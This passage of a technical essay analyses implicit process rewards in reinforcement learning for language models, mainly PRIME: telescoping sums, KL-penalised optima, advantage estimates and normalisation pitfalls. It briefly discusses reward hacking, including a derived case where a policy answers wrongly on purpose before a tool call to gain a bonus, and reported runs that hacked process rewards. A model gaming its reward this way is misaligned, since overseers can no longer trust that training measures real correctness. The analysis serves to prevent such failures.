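We reuse the reward model from the previous section, which gives AA a probability of 0.72, and assume that AB is the only correct answer. The two models stay fixed in the table, and only β, which rescales the log-ratios, changes.

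| Answer | Outcome reward | Log-ratio $\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 1.058 | 1.058 | 0.053 |
| AB | 1 | −1.139 | −0.139 | 0.943 |
| BA | 0 | −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.046 |
| BB | 0 | −0.916 | −0.916 | −0.046 |

At β = 1, the best policy always writes AA, which is wrong. At β = 0.05, it writes AB. It switches at β = 0.455, where β times the difference of 2.197 between the two log-ratios equals 1.

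This reward model is bad, since it favours a wrong answer over the right one by a factor of nine. The second case is still safe because the added totals are small compared with the outcome reward. Telescoping can't be the reason, since it holds at both values of β.

### When a wrong answer overtakes a right one

The general condition follows directly from the totals. Let $y^+$ be a correct answer and $y^-$ a wrong one, with outcome rewards of 1 and 0. The wrong answer scores higher when

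$$\log \frac{\pi_\phi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)} - \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} > \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Both sides are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. At β = 0.05 the threshold is 20 nats, which sounds like a lot, because the ratio for the wrong answer has to be 485 million times as large as the ratio for the right one. But log-ratios add up over tokens:

| β | Difference needed for a reversal | Average per token, 500 tokens | Average per token, 5,000 tokens |
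|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.05 | 20 nats | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 2 | 0.2 |

A difference of 0.04 nats per token means that, relative to the reference, the reward model raises each token's probability by about 4% more in the wrong answer than in the right one. A mild style preference could produce that difference. At β = 0.001, the value in PRIME-RL's code, the same 500-token answers would need an average difference of 2 nats per token, which is much harder to reach. A small β keeps the token rewards from outweighing the outcome reward only if no later step scales them back up.

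Reversals can happen more easily when the answers differ in length. Suppose the log-ratio averages 0.03 per token in both answers, but the correct one has 500 tokens and the wrong one has 1,500. Their total log-ratios are 15 and 45. At β = 0.05, the difference of 30 nats adds 1.5 to the wrong answer's relative reward, so it gets the higher total even though its average per token is the same.

For a verifier with other scores, the threshold is the difference between the two scores, divided by β. Feng and colleagues use scores of +1 and −1, which would double the threshold to 40 nats at β = 0.05.

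The reward can reverse the order of two answers without changing what the best policy writes. Without a KL penalty, the best policy writes the answer with the highest total reward, so it stays correct as long as one correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, even if other correct answers don't. During training, though, the policy only learns from the answers it samples. If the only correct answer among them scores lower than a wrong one, training will push the policy towards the wrong one.

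Sampling from the reference model is a poor way to find wrong answers that score higher than correct ones. By the normalisation constraint, at most one in 485 million of the reference model's answers can have a log-ratio of 20 or more. If some correct answer has a log-ratio of at least zero, any wrong answer that beats it at β = 0.05 is in that group. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards such answers, so the check should use fresh samples from the current policy. For each prompt with both right and wrong answers, it should compare the totals $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$ and count how often a wrong answer has the higher total.

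### Ties among correct answers

Even when no wrong answer has the highest total reward, the added reward usually changes the set of optimal policies. With only a 0-or-1 verifier reward and no KL penalty, every policy that writes only correct answers is optimal, no matter how often it writes each one. The added reward usually gives some correct answers a higher total than others, so only some of those policies remain optimal.

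If AB and BA were both correct in the example, their totals at β = 0.05 would be 0.943 and 0.954. Before the implicit reward is added, an optimal policy could write either one or alternate between them, but afterwards the only optimal policy always writes BA. A smaller positive β shrinks the difference without removing it, so BA remains the only optimal output.

This may not matter if accuracy is the only goal, but it does if the trainer also wants varied solutions, or if the reward model gives higher scores to correct answers that are long or hard to read. If a faulty answer key makes the verifier reject every answer to a prompt, all answers tie at zero and $r_\phi$ alone determines the optimum. "Policy-preserving" is therefore too strong a term for a run with a small β. It would be more accurate to say that the best policies still give correct answers, if this has been checked.

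### Subtracting the sum at the last token

There is a simple repair, which is to set the potential of every finished answer to zero. In practice this means subtracting $r_\phi(y)$ from the reward of the last token. That token then receives

$$r_o(y) + r_T - r_\phi(y) = r_o(y) - q_{T-1}$$

while all earlier tokens keep their rewards. The total is $r_o(y)$ again, for any reward model and any β.

In the example at β = 1, the first token of AB receives a reward of 0.470 and the second receives 1 − 0.470 = 0.530, for a total of 1. The two tokens of AA receive 0.470 and −0.470, for a total of 0. The correct answer, AB, again has the higher total, although the token rewards still come from the bad reward model.

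*HarnessMDP* (2026), a paper on a method for controlling the software around a language-model agent, proves this result for the finite, undiscounted case. Its experiments set all the potentials to zero and use only the final score, so they don't test whether shaping helps.

The repair has some practical traps:

- The subtraction has to cover the whole sum. Setting the last token's own log-ratio to zero leaves $q_{T-1}$ in the total.
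- Answers that hit the length limit need the same correction at their last token.
- With a discount, the correction at the end has to undo earlier discounting. At γ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens, the first token's reward enters the correction multiplied by about 23,000, so γ = 1 is the sensible choice.

A simple unit test can add up all the rewards that the training code assigns to each answer, including the outcome reward, and check that the total equals $r_o(y)$.

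The repair also stops the reward model from making one finished answer worth more than another. If an answer's log-ratio is 100 and β = 0.05, the process rewards sum to 5, and the repair subtracts all of it at the last token, leaving only the verifier's reward of at most 1. If the reward model was better than the verifier in some respect, for instance because it recognised sound reasoning behind a correct answer, that information no longer affects the optimum. A trainer who wants it to count should leave out the repair and accept a different objective.

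*Length Value Model* shows how a potential can be useful without becoming part of the objective. Its potential comes from a model of answer length. Because the potential is zero at the end of the answer, it doesn't reward short answers as such and only changes when the policy receives the signal.

### A potential difference with two loose ends

Feng and colleagues also use the potential argument, and their case shows why both ends of the sum are worth checking. Their bonus for a tool call is the score after the call minus the score before it, which they treat as a difference of potentials. Their proof correctly requires the potential to be zero at the end. They say their method only approximates the setting of the proof because it normalises the bonus across a group of answers, and they call the proof a soundness argument, not an end-to-end guarantee.

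The gap is larger than that caveat suggests. The bonus contains only one difference in potential. It doesn't subtract the later potential when the answer ends, or add the difference in potential between the prompt and the moment before the call. The potential before the call depends on the policy's own reasoning, so it isn't a constant.

A simplified derivation, which ignores the method's normalisation, format reward and rules for distributing credit, shows the effect. The bonus has a weight of 0.15. A model that is right both before and after the call earns 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 1. A model that is wrong before the call and right after it earns 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.3. The best policy would be to answer wrongly on purpose before the call and correctly after it. The actual method may not have this problem, but the potential argument doesn't rule it out.

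### Redistributing a reward is different from adding one

If a designer has already decided to train on the sequence reward $r_\phi(y)$, telescoping does guarantee that spreading it over the tokens as $r_1, \dots, r_T$ keeps the same optimal policy as giving it all at the last token. Every answer receives the same total either way, so every policy has the same expected return.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) give the general version of this result in *RUDDER*. They call two decision processes *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. The processes are *strictly* return-equivalent if the expected return is also the same for every episode. In Theorem 1, they show that redistributing a reward over the steps of an episode keeps the optimal policies. This requires no potential function or terminal condition,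 because the total reward doesn't change.

For this reason, Bahrpeyma classes redistribution separately from shaping, and gives the example of Chan and colleagues (2024), who spread a text's final score over its tokens. A redistribution needs its own proof that it preserves the optimal policy, which follows from the redistributed rewards having the same total as the original reward.

Spreading $r_\phi(y)$ over the tokens is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy for $r_\phi$, but not for the verifier's reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues allow redistributing either the actual return or a model's prediction of it. If the prediction is wrong for some answers, redistributing it preserves the optimal policy for the prediction, which may not be optimal for the actual return.

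The last-token repair also redistributes the outcome reward, because the tokens of each answer earn $r_o(y)$ in total after the repair. The reward model then affects only how this total is divided among the tokens.

However, an agent learns faster from some redistributions than from others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal when the expected future reward is zero at every step, so each action's immediate reward already contains its full effect. They show that the expected reward for a step must then be the difference between the policy's consecutive action values. They also argue that learning can still be exponentially slow when a shaping reward is added but the original delayed reward stays in place.

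Implicit process rewards generally don't meet this standard. If the next token is sampled from the reference model, its expected reward is −β times a KL divergence, as a formula in *From r to Q* shows. If the token is sampled from the reward model, its expected reward is +β times a different KL divergence. In the two-token example with β = 1, the expected reward remaining after the prefix A is −0.511 under the reference model and +0.368 under the reward model. So the log-ratios are a valid redistribution of $r_\phi(y)$, but not necessarily the one that makes learning easiest, even with a perfect reward model.

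### The optimum with a KL penalty

The analysis so far has mostly left out the KL penalty. With a penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over many answers and has an exact formula. The penalty's weight, $\beta_{\text{KL}}$ in the first section, is written λ here to distinguish it from the β inside the token rewards. For any total reward $R(y)$, the objective $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward minus λ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

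The solution is well known. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, use it to derive token scores for selecting training data. In the notation here it is

$$\pi_R(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. (*From r to Q* prints the formula without the division by the penalty weight, which is correct only when the weight is 1.) To see why this is the optimum, solve it for $R(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective:

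$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_R)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when π equals $\pi_R$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_R$ is the only optimum.

Now put in $R(y) = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$. Since $r_\phi(y)$ is itself a log-ratio, it turns into powers of the two models' probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{add}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\beta/\lambda}\; \pi_\phi(y)^{\beta/\lambda}\; e^{r_o(y)/\lambda}$$

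This formula and the consequences below are derivations from the closed form and not results from the cited papers.

Without the added reward, the optimum would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r_o(y)/\lambda}$. Adding the reward leaves the exponential factor unchanged but changes the model to which the penalty ties the policy. If λ = β, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_\phi(y)\, e^{r_o(y)/\beta}$, so adding the token rewards has the same effect as replacing the reference model with the reward model in the KL penalty. If λ is larger than β, the policy is tied to a weighted geometric mean of the two models. If λ is smaller than β, the exponent of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is negative and the formula extrapolates beyond the reward model. For example, with β = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, it multiplies every log-ratio between the reward model and the reference model by five.

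The ratio β/λ thus determines how strongly the reward model affects the optimum, and a small β gives no protection if λ is much smaller still. Here is the probability of the correct answer AB in the two-token example, with β = 1:

| KL weight λ | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward plus token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 24% |
| 1 | 48% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 8% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

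With the outcome reward alone, relaxing the penalty lets the policy shift further toward correct responses, as expected. With the token rewards added, relaxing the penalty makes the optimal policy worse, because it also lets the policy shift further toward AA. The last-token repair restores the values in the middle column at every λ.

A perfectly fitted reward model does not cause this failure, but it still changes the penalised optimum. Its token rewards sum to the outcome reward minus a constant for the prompt, so adding them to the outcome reward gives $2r_o(y)$ minus that constant. Doubling the reward is equivalent to halving the KL weight λ, so the policy becomes more accurate and moves further from the reference than one would expect from the stated λ. In a comparison with an outcome-only run at the same λ, the token rewards would therefore appear to cause an improvement that a smaller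 λ could have produced.

### What replacement gives

If the token rewards replace the outcome reward, the optimum is the same expression without the last factor:

$$\pi_{\text{replace}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\beta/\lambda}\; \pi_\phi(y)^{\beta/\lambda}$$

For λ = β this is $\pi_\phi$. Reinforcement learning that reached the optimum would reproduce the reward model that the trainer already had. If that model is exactly optimal for the outcome reward under the same penalty, the trained policy is too, which agrees with *From r to Q*. Otherwise the policy has the same errors as the reward model, and copying that model would have taken less compute. Training can still be worthwhile when the policy is a different model or when training stops before reaching the optimum.

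For λ = 0, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest ratio $\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which can be very unlikely under the reward model $\pi_\phi$ itself. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.5 under the reward model and 0.1 under the reference, while another has probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$. The ratios are five and a million, so at β = 0.05 the first answer earns a reward of 0.08 and the second earns 0.69. The optimal policy therefore always generates the second answer, even though the reward model would generate it only about once in a million samples.

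This couldn't happen with an exactly fitted reward model, because all correct answers would have the same ratio and wrong answers would have a lower one. A real reward model is trained on a limited sample, and its ratios are least reliable for answers that are rare under both models. A KL penalty keeps the policy away from most of those answers, so it is especially important when there is no verifier to reject them.

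## Putting the reward into the advantage estimate

An answer's total reward determines which policy is optimal, but a policy-gradient method needs an advantage for every token. With γ = 1, the implicit process rewards from token $t$ onward telescope just as the whole sum does, except that the prefix score before token $t$ is left over:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k = q_T - q_{t-1} = r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$$

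Adding the outcome reward gives the advantage estimate

$$\hat{A}_t = r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$$

### A sequence reward and a baseline

The outcome reward $r_o(y)$ and the sequence log-ratio $r_\phi(y)$ have the same value at every token of the answer, as they would if the trainer paid both at the last token. The prefix score $q_{t-1}$ depends only on tokens before $y_t$, which makes it a baseline, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The token rewards therefore contribute one sequence-level reward and one baseline. (This split is a derivation from the telescoping sum. It assumes that the reward model stays fixed during the update and that the policy hasn't changed since it wrote the answers.)

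Token rewards give the same expected gradient as computing the single number $r_\phi(y)$ and crediting it to the whole answer. The token-level detail can only change how noisy the gradient estimate is, but that can still matter a lot because a real run estimates the gradient from a few answers per prompt.

The table illustrates this with the two-token example, showing the choice of the second token after A. It uses the reward model that favours AA, with β = 1, AB as the only correct answer and a policy that is still uniform. The last column gives the expected gradient for the logit of A (the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability), so a positive value moves the policy towards the wrong answer AA.

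| Advantage estimate | Second token of AA | Second token of AB | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_o(y)$ | 0 | 1 | −0.250 |
| $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$ | −0.470 | 0.530 | −0.250 |
| $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$ | 1.058 | −0.139 | +0.299 |
| $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$ | 0.588 | −0.609 | +0.299 |

Subtracting the prefix score shifts both advantages by 0.470 and leaves the gradient alone. Adding $r_\phi(y)$ reverses the gradient's sign.

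### PRIME's comparison of four estimates

In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, which introduced PRIME, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the implicit reward model works better as a source of rewards or of values. They tried three of the four estimates in that table and one that uses an ordinary value model. The table lists their estimates for γ = 1, with the sum of token rewards in the last row written in telescoped form. The scores are averages over seven maths and coding benchmarks after 240 training steps.

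| Name used here | Advantage at token $t$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $r_o(y)$ | 36.0 |
| Value head | $r_o(y) - V(s_{t-1})$ | 35.8 |
| Prefix baseline | $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$ | 36.6 |
| Dense return | $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1}$ | 37.8 |

The outcome-only variant is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. The value-head variant adds a small output layer that learns to predict the return, as in PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization). The dense-return variant did best, and Cui and colleagues conclude that process reward models "work better than value models in RL for LLMs".

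Dense return scores 1.2 points higher than prefix baseline. Both subtract the same prefix score at the same tokens, and they differ by exactly $r_\phi(y)$, which is the same for every token of an answer. If the difference in scores is real, it comes from adding a sequence-level reward rather than from assigning credit to individual tokens.

The prefix baseline is also the estimate that meets the terminal condition. The last-token repair gives the last token a reward of $r_o(y) - q_{T-1}$, so the return from token $t$ is $r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues describe PRIME as potential-based shaping and say that such shaping speeds up learning without affecting the optimal policy, in line with their results. That guarantee covers the prefix baseline, but PRIME uses the dense return, which adds $r_\phi(y)$ to the objective and scored higher.

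The differences are small, and the published table has no error bars. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, prefix baseline scored 16.7%, while outcome only and dense return both scored 6.7%, a difference of three problems. Those three problems account for prefix baseline's small lead over outcome only in the overall average. Without AIME, the averages (recomputed from the published scores) are 40.8 for outcome only, 40.0 for prefix baseline and 42.9 for dense return, whose lead over both is larger than when AIME is included.

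### Why the prefix score may be a poor baseline

A baseline cannot bias the gradient, but it can make the estimate much noisier, so one has to check how much noise the prefix baseline adds before crediting the whole difference to the sequence reward.

A good baseline predicts the return, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a value function for this. With a 0-or-1 verifier, the value of a prefix is the policy's probability of success from that point. The prefix score is on a different scale, since it starts at zero for every prompt, easy or hard, and can then rise above 1 or fall below 0.

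Suppose the policy succeeds half the time and the prefix score has reached 5, the total from the earlier example with 1,000 tokens and β = 0.05. If the return is $r_o(y)$ alone, the average squared advantage is 20.5 with the prefix baseline, 0.5 with no baseline and 0.25 with the true success rate as the baseline. The prefix score can still be a good baseline for the dense return $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$, because $r_\phi(y)$ contains the same 5 and the subtraction removes it.

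A perfect reward model would not entirely solve this. Take the perfectly fitted model from earlier, with β = 0.05 and a prompt that the reference solves half the time. Suppose the policy still equals the reference and a single token in each answer decides whether the answer is correct. The next table is derived from the formulas above and is not a result from Cui and colleagues.

| Token | True success rate as baseline | Prefix baseline | Dense return |
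|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, deciding token | 0.5 | 1 | 1.035 |
| Correct answer, later tokens | 0 | 0.965 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, deciding token | −0.5 | 0 | −0.965 |
| Wrong answer, later tokens | 0 | 0.965 | 0 |

The prefix baseline gives the fatal token an advantage of zero and then rewards every token after it. Over many samples this does no harm, because all possible next tokens get the same 0.965 and the effects cancel. In a batch with four answers per prompt, as Cui and colleagues use, it adds noise. The dense return penalises the fatal token and neither rewards nor penalises the tokens after it, which is much closer to what we want.

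Every advantage under prefix baseline is too high by 0.965, the soft value of the prompt, because a perfect reward model's prefix score equals the soft value of the prefix minus that of the prompt. Also subtracting the group's mean outcome would bring the advantages of the two deciding tokens to +0.5 and −0.5. The comparison of four estimates doesn't include this version.

The prefix scores may also be unreliable because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the scoring is trained on whole answers but applied to prefixes. Training passes the log-ratio of the whole answer through a sigmoid to fit the correctness label, so only the final score $q_T$ is compared with a label. The sigmoid treats that score as log-odds, where 0 means an even chance that the answer is correct and 3 means about 95%.

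An easy baseline to try is therefore $\sigma(q_{t-1})$, the sigmoid of the prefix score. It lies between 0 and 1, and it can't bias the gradient because it still depends only on the prefix. It is an open question whether it predicts success from an unfinished answer, but a trainer could check this on logged answers first.

### The missing control

The four estimates leave out $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$, where the trainer pays the whole log-ratio at the last token. Arranged by what each one adds and subtracts, the gap is obvious:

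| | No prefix score subtracted | Prefix score subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 36.0 | 36.6 |
| Outcome reward plus $r_\phi(y)$ | not in the comparison | 37.8 |

The missing estimate has the same expected gradient as dense return, so comparing the two would show how much the token-level baseline helps. If dense return did better, the prefix score would be helping by reducing noise, but if they performed equally well, the token scores would have no benefit beyond their sum. The experiment only requires changing where the code puts the reward, with no extra model. A group-mean baseline would be preferable, so that a badly centred reward doesn't distort the result.

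$r_\phi(y)$ might help by carrying information that the verifier lacks, such as a preference for sound reasoning among answers that are all correct. It might also help even if it only repeats the verifier. A perfect fit gives $2r_o(y)$ minus a constant for the prompt. Doubling the reward should matter little in PRIME's setup, which has no KL penalty and uses AdamW, an optimiser whose step size depends only weakly on the gradient's overall scale. The constant could matter more, because with the outcome reward alone every wrong answer gets an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing directly from failures, whereas a negative $r_\phi(y)$ pushes it away from them.

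Better centring can't easily explain the whole improvement, though. In the leave-one-out version of PRIME, the outcome reward already has a group-mean baseline, and adding process rewards still raised the average from 36.9 to 41.0. But that version also contains a length term, described below, so it doesn't isolate the effect of $r_\phi(y)$ either.

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) gives a different explanation for a similar comparison. Its method, P2T, extracts token rewards from an existing process reward model trained to judge reasoning steps. The paper attributes P2T's gains over PRIME to how the token-level credit is obtained and what it measures. This may be right, but the two methods use different reward models, so they presumably differ in the total reward they assign to an answer as well as in how they distribute it over tokens. A fair test of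 the distribution would give each answer the same total under both methods.

### Discounting the token rewards

Everything so far depends on γ = 1. PRIME's general formula (Equation 5) allows a discount on the process rewards but applies none to the outcome reward. The implicit rewards are the differences $\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$, with $\Phi_t = q_t$, whereas potential-based shaping uses $\gamma\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$.

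In the discounted sum, $\Phi_t$ appears once with weight $\gamma^{t-1}$, from the reward for token $t$, and once with weight $-\gamma^{t}$, from the reward for token $t+1$. These no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} (\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}) = \gamma^{T-1} \Phi_T - \Phi_0 + (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} \Phi_t$$

$\Phi_0$ is zero here. The remaining weights are all positive and add up to 1, so the discounted total is a weighted average of the prefix scores. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 tokens, the first 69 prefixes get half of the weight and the finished answer gets only 0.004%. The finished answer's score is the sequence log-ratio, the only quantity that training fitted to correctness labels. The discounted total therefore mainly rewards answers whose log-ratio rises early.

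This changes the expected gradient as well as its variance. It differs from the length penalty in the first section, which came from the opposite mismatch, a discounted shaping term in an undiscounted return. A trainer who wants the split into a sequence reward and a baseline should set γ to exactly 1.

### A mean subtracted at every token

PRIME's default estimator is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer with the mean of the other answers to the same prompt. For the outcome reward this is the usual baseline. For the process rewards, Equation 5 subtracts the mean from *every token reward* before adding them up. Write $m$ for that mean. With γ = 1, the process part of the advantage becomes

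$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} (r_k - m) = r_\phi(y) - q_{t-1} - (T - t + 1)\, m$$

The factor $T - t + 1$ counts the tokens from $t$ to the end of the answer. Later tokens determine when the answer ends, so the new term isn't a baseline, even though $m$ itself comes only from other answers. Splitting it into $Tm$ and $(t-1)m$ shows how much of it matters. The part $(t-1)m$ depends only on the position and drops out of the expected gradient. The part $Tm$ stays, so training maximises

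$$r_o(y) + r_\phi(y) - m\,T$$

with $m$ treated as a constant. Length has become part of the reward (again a derivation, not something that Cui and colleagues discuss). If the mean is −0.002 per token, an answer of 500 tokens gains 1.0 and an answer of 800 tokens gains 1.6. The difference of 0.6 is more than half of what the verifier pays for being right. For two answers with the same log-ratio, a wrong one overtakes a correct one as soon as it is more than 500 tokens longer.

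We would expect a negative mean early in training. While the policy is close to the reference, the average token reward is −β times a KL divergence, so at β = 0.05 a divergence of only 0.04 nats per token gives a mean of −0.002. If the policy later moves towards the reward model, the mean can become positive, which turns the length bonus into a length penalty.

If the average reward per token is $-0.002$, the plain sum $r_\phi(y)$ favours short answers. Subtracting $m$ at each token has the benefit of removing that trend, so an answer that earns exactly the average rate gets zero at any length. But the reward model was trained to predict correctness from the sum, so two answers with equal sums have equal predicted correctness, and Equation 5 scores the longer one higher whenever $m$ is negative.

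The same subtraction undermines an argument in another appendix of the paper. Cui and colleagues note that the best-fitting log-ratio equals the outcome reward plus a constant for the prompt, and say that the constant cancels because PRIME uses rewards relative to the group. This is true if the code subtracts the mean of the other answers' totals once, but if it subtracts a per-token mean at every position, the constant cancels only when the lengths happen to match. With a constant of −0.965, an 800-token answer in a group whose other answers have 500 tokens gets a bonus of about 0.58 from the constant alone.

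The published description of the mean is also ambiguous. As printed, Equation 5 averages the log-ratios of whole answers, but the text refers to "averaged implicit process rewards", and the corresponding formula for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) divides each answer's log-ratio by its length. The per-token reading is almost certainly intended, since subtracting a whole answer's total from each token's reward would produce absurd numbers. Anyone who reuses the released code should check which convention it uses.

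A small test can settle it. Give the advantage function two answers to one prompt, with 500 and 800 tokens, a reward of −0.002 for every token, γ = 1 and no outcome reward. The advantages of the first tokens reveal what the code does:

| What the code subtracts | 500-token answer | 800-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Per-token mean, at every token | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the totals, once | 0.6 | −0.6 |
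| Mean of the totals, at every token | 799 | 798.4 |

Subtracting the mean of the totals once preserves the expected gradient for $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$. Subtracting the other answers' average remaining reward at each position also preserves it, because neither quantity depends on how the current answer continues.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. With a single reward, the division mostly changes how much each prompt counts. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is 0.5 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.22 for one with 5%, so dividing by it makes each unit of reward count 2.3 times as much on the second prompt. The division changes the expected gradient over the whole batch but not the ranking of answers to any one prompt.

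With two rewards, the ranking can change too. Dividing the sum $r_o(y) + r_\phi(y)$ by one standard deviation keeps the proportions between the rewards, but dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes them by an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Even if the log-ratios in a group differ by only a thousandth, the division makes these differences as large as the difference between right and wrong. A small β doesn't prevent this, because β cancels when the reward is divided by its standard deviation.

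The GRPO formula that Cui and colleagues print divides every token reward by the standard deviation of the *per-token averages*, then sums the results over the answer. If a 500-token answer has an average token reward one standard deviation above the group's mean, and γ = 1, the process part of its first token's advantage is 500, while the outcome part is usually around 1. The verifier would then have little effect on the advantage. The GRPO run still scored 37.8, compared with 36.1 for its outcome-only counterpart. Perhaps the learned reward tracked correctness closely enough for training to work anyway, or the code rescales something that the formula doesn't show.

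*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* notes that PRIME's leave-one-out version doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so this problem is specific to the GRPO variant. Feng and colleagues normalise their two rewards separately, use each in its own clipped loss, and add the losses with explicit weights. This makes the choice of mixture visible, although the weights apply to rewards already rescaled within each group. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the parts of modern training pipelines that make it necessary to re-examine optimality guarantees.

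### Value models with λ below 1

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) reduces noise by relying partly on a value model's predictions instead of the rewards that followed. It adds up one-step prediction errors with weights 1, λ, λ² and so on. (This λ is not the KL weight from the previous section.) At λ = 1 and γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the value model is only a baseline. When λ is below 1, those predictions remain, so an inaccurate value model changes the expected gradient.

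Implicit rewards add a trap. Suppose that a trainer uses the prefix score as the value model, as in prefix baseline, but sets λ below 1. The prediction error at each token before the last is $q_k - q_{k-1}$, which is just the implicit reward $r_k$. The estimate is then

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} \lambda^{k-t} r_k + \lambda^{T-t} \left(r_o(y) - q_{T-1}\right)$$

With λ = 0.95, the outcome reward reaches a token 100 positions before the end with a weight of 0.006, so for most of a long answer the policy learns almost entirely from the implicit rewards. This turns the safest of PRIME's uses of the reward model into the riskiest, because of a parameter that many people think of as a way to control noise. Cui and colleagues set λ = 1 in their comparison, so their result for the prefix baseline doesn't have this bias.

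A related mistake is to put the token rewards into the return while training the value model only on the outcome reward. Then λ acts as a discount on the token rewards and produces the same leftover sum as in the section on discounting, with λ in place of γ.

### Clipping

PRIME updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss. Once a token's probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction since sampling, the loss stops moving it further in that direction. The advantage's sign determines whether the loss raises or lowers the probability, and a baseline can change that sign. So with clipping, the choice of baseline affects the expected update as well as its variance.

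The first update after sampling doesn't have this effect because no probability has changed yet. In their longest run, Cui and colleagues made 3,200 gradient steps over 800 rounds of sampling, or four per round, so three out of four updates can involve clipping. The effect is probably small when the policy moves slowly, but it could cause a difference in performance between dense return and its missing control that isn't just noise.

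Clipping the *rewards* is a cruder change because they no longer add up to the log-ratio, which changes the expected gradient. In the two-token example with β = 1, clipping each token reward to [−1, 1] changes the total for AB from −1.139 to −0.530 and leaves the total for AA at 1.058. If outliers are a problem, it is better to limit the baseline, because it can be any function of the prefix.

### Length normalisation and truncated answers

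Dividing an answer's rewards by its length replaces their sum with an average. A total log-ratio of 20 then counts twice as much in a 500-token answer as in a 1,000-token one, which changes both the objective and the expected gradient. Dividing the *loss* by the answer's length has a similar effect on all rewards, including the verifier's. Training then reinforces each token more strongly in short correct answers and penalizes each token less in long wrong ones. Dividing everything by a constant, such as the maximum length, only rescales the gradient.

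An answer that hits the length limit has no end token. Its rewards still telescope, but they sum to the score of an unfinished prefix. Under dense return, the sequence reward can therefore be positive even though the verifier's reward is zero, and the expected gradient may make hitting the limit more likely. The intermediate prefix scores are still valid baselines, and prefix baseline keeps the total reward at the verifier's zero.

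Some trainers remove truncated answers from the batch on the grounds that their scores are unreliable, so reaching the length limit no longer counts as a failure. This also changes the expected gradient, since later tokens determine whether an answer stays in the batch.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

PURE (Process sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning, 2025) credits each step with the minimum of the rewards from that step onward, instead of their sum. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that PURE does this because process rewards are imperfect, and adding them up accumulates their errors and lets a policy exploit steps with spuriously high scores. With a minimum, padding an answer with high-scoring steps can't raise its value.

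For implicit rewards, taking the minimum instead of the sum changes the objective and thus the expected gradient. The minimum does not telescope, and it may rank answers differently from the log-ratio. In the two-token example, the minimum is 0.470 for AA, −1.609 for AB and −0.916 for BA and BB. Both the minimum and the sum rank AB last, but the sum does so by a much smaller margin. The disagreement can be worse with longer answers, because one unusual word with a large negative log-ratio determines the value of a whole derivation.

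The normalisation constraint caps the gains on probable tokens but not the losses, so the minimum reward is nearly always negative and tends to fall as an answer gets longer. PURE's method suits scores given to each step on its own. An implicit reward is the difference between two prefix scores, which by itself is weak evidence of whether a step is correct.

Taking the minimum doesn't reliably prevent exploitation either. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with PURE's code. In runs that also used a verifier, it added the process and verifier terms with equal weights. Some of its results come from the last checkpoint saved before reward hacking began. With one combination of a process reward model and a verifier, one of three runs failed before its first checkpoint.

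## Training the reward model from outcome labels

The link between the sequence log-ratio $r_\phi(y)$ and correctness comes from training, usually on finished answers that a verifier has marked right or wrong.

### The two main losses

*Cross-entropy* treats $r_\phi(y)$ as the log-odds that the answer is correct:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -r_o(y) \log \sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1 - r_o(y)) \log\left[1 - \sigma(r_\phi(y))\right]$$

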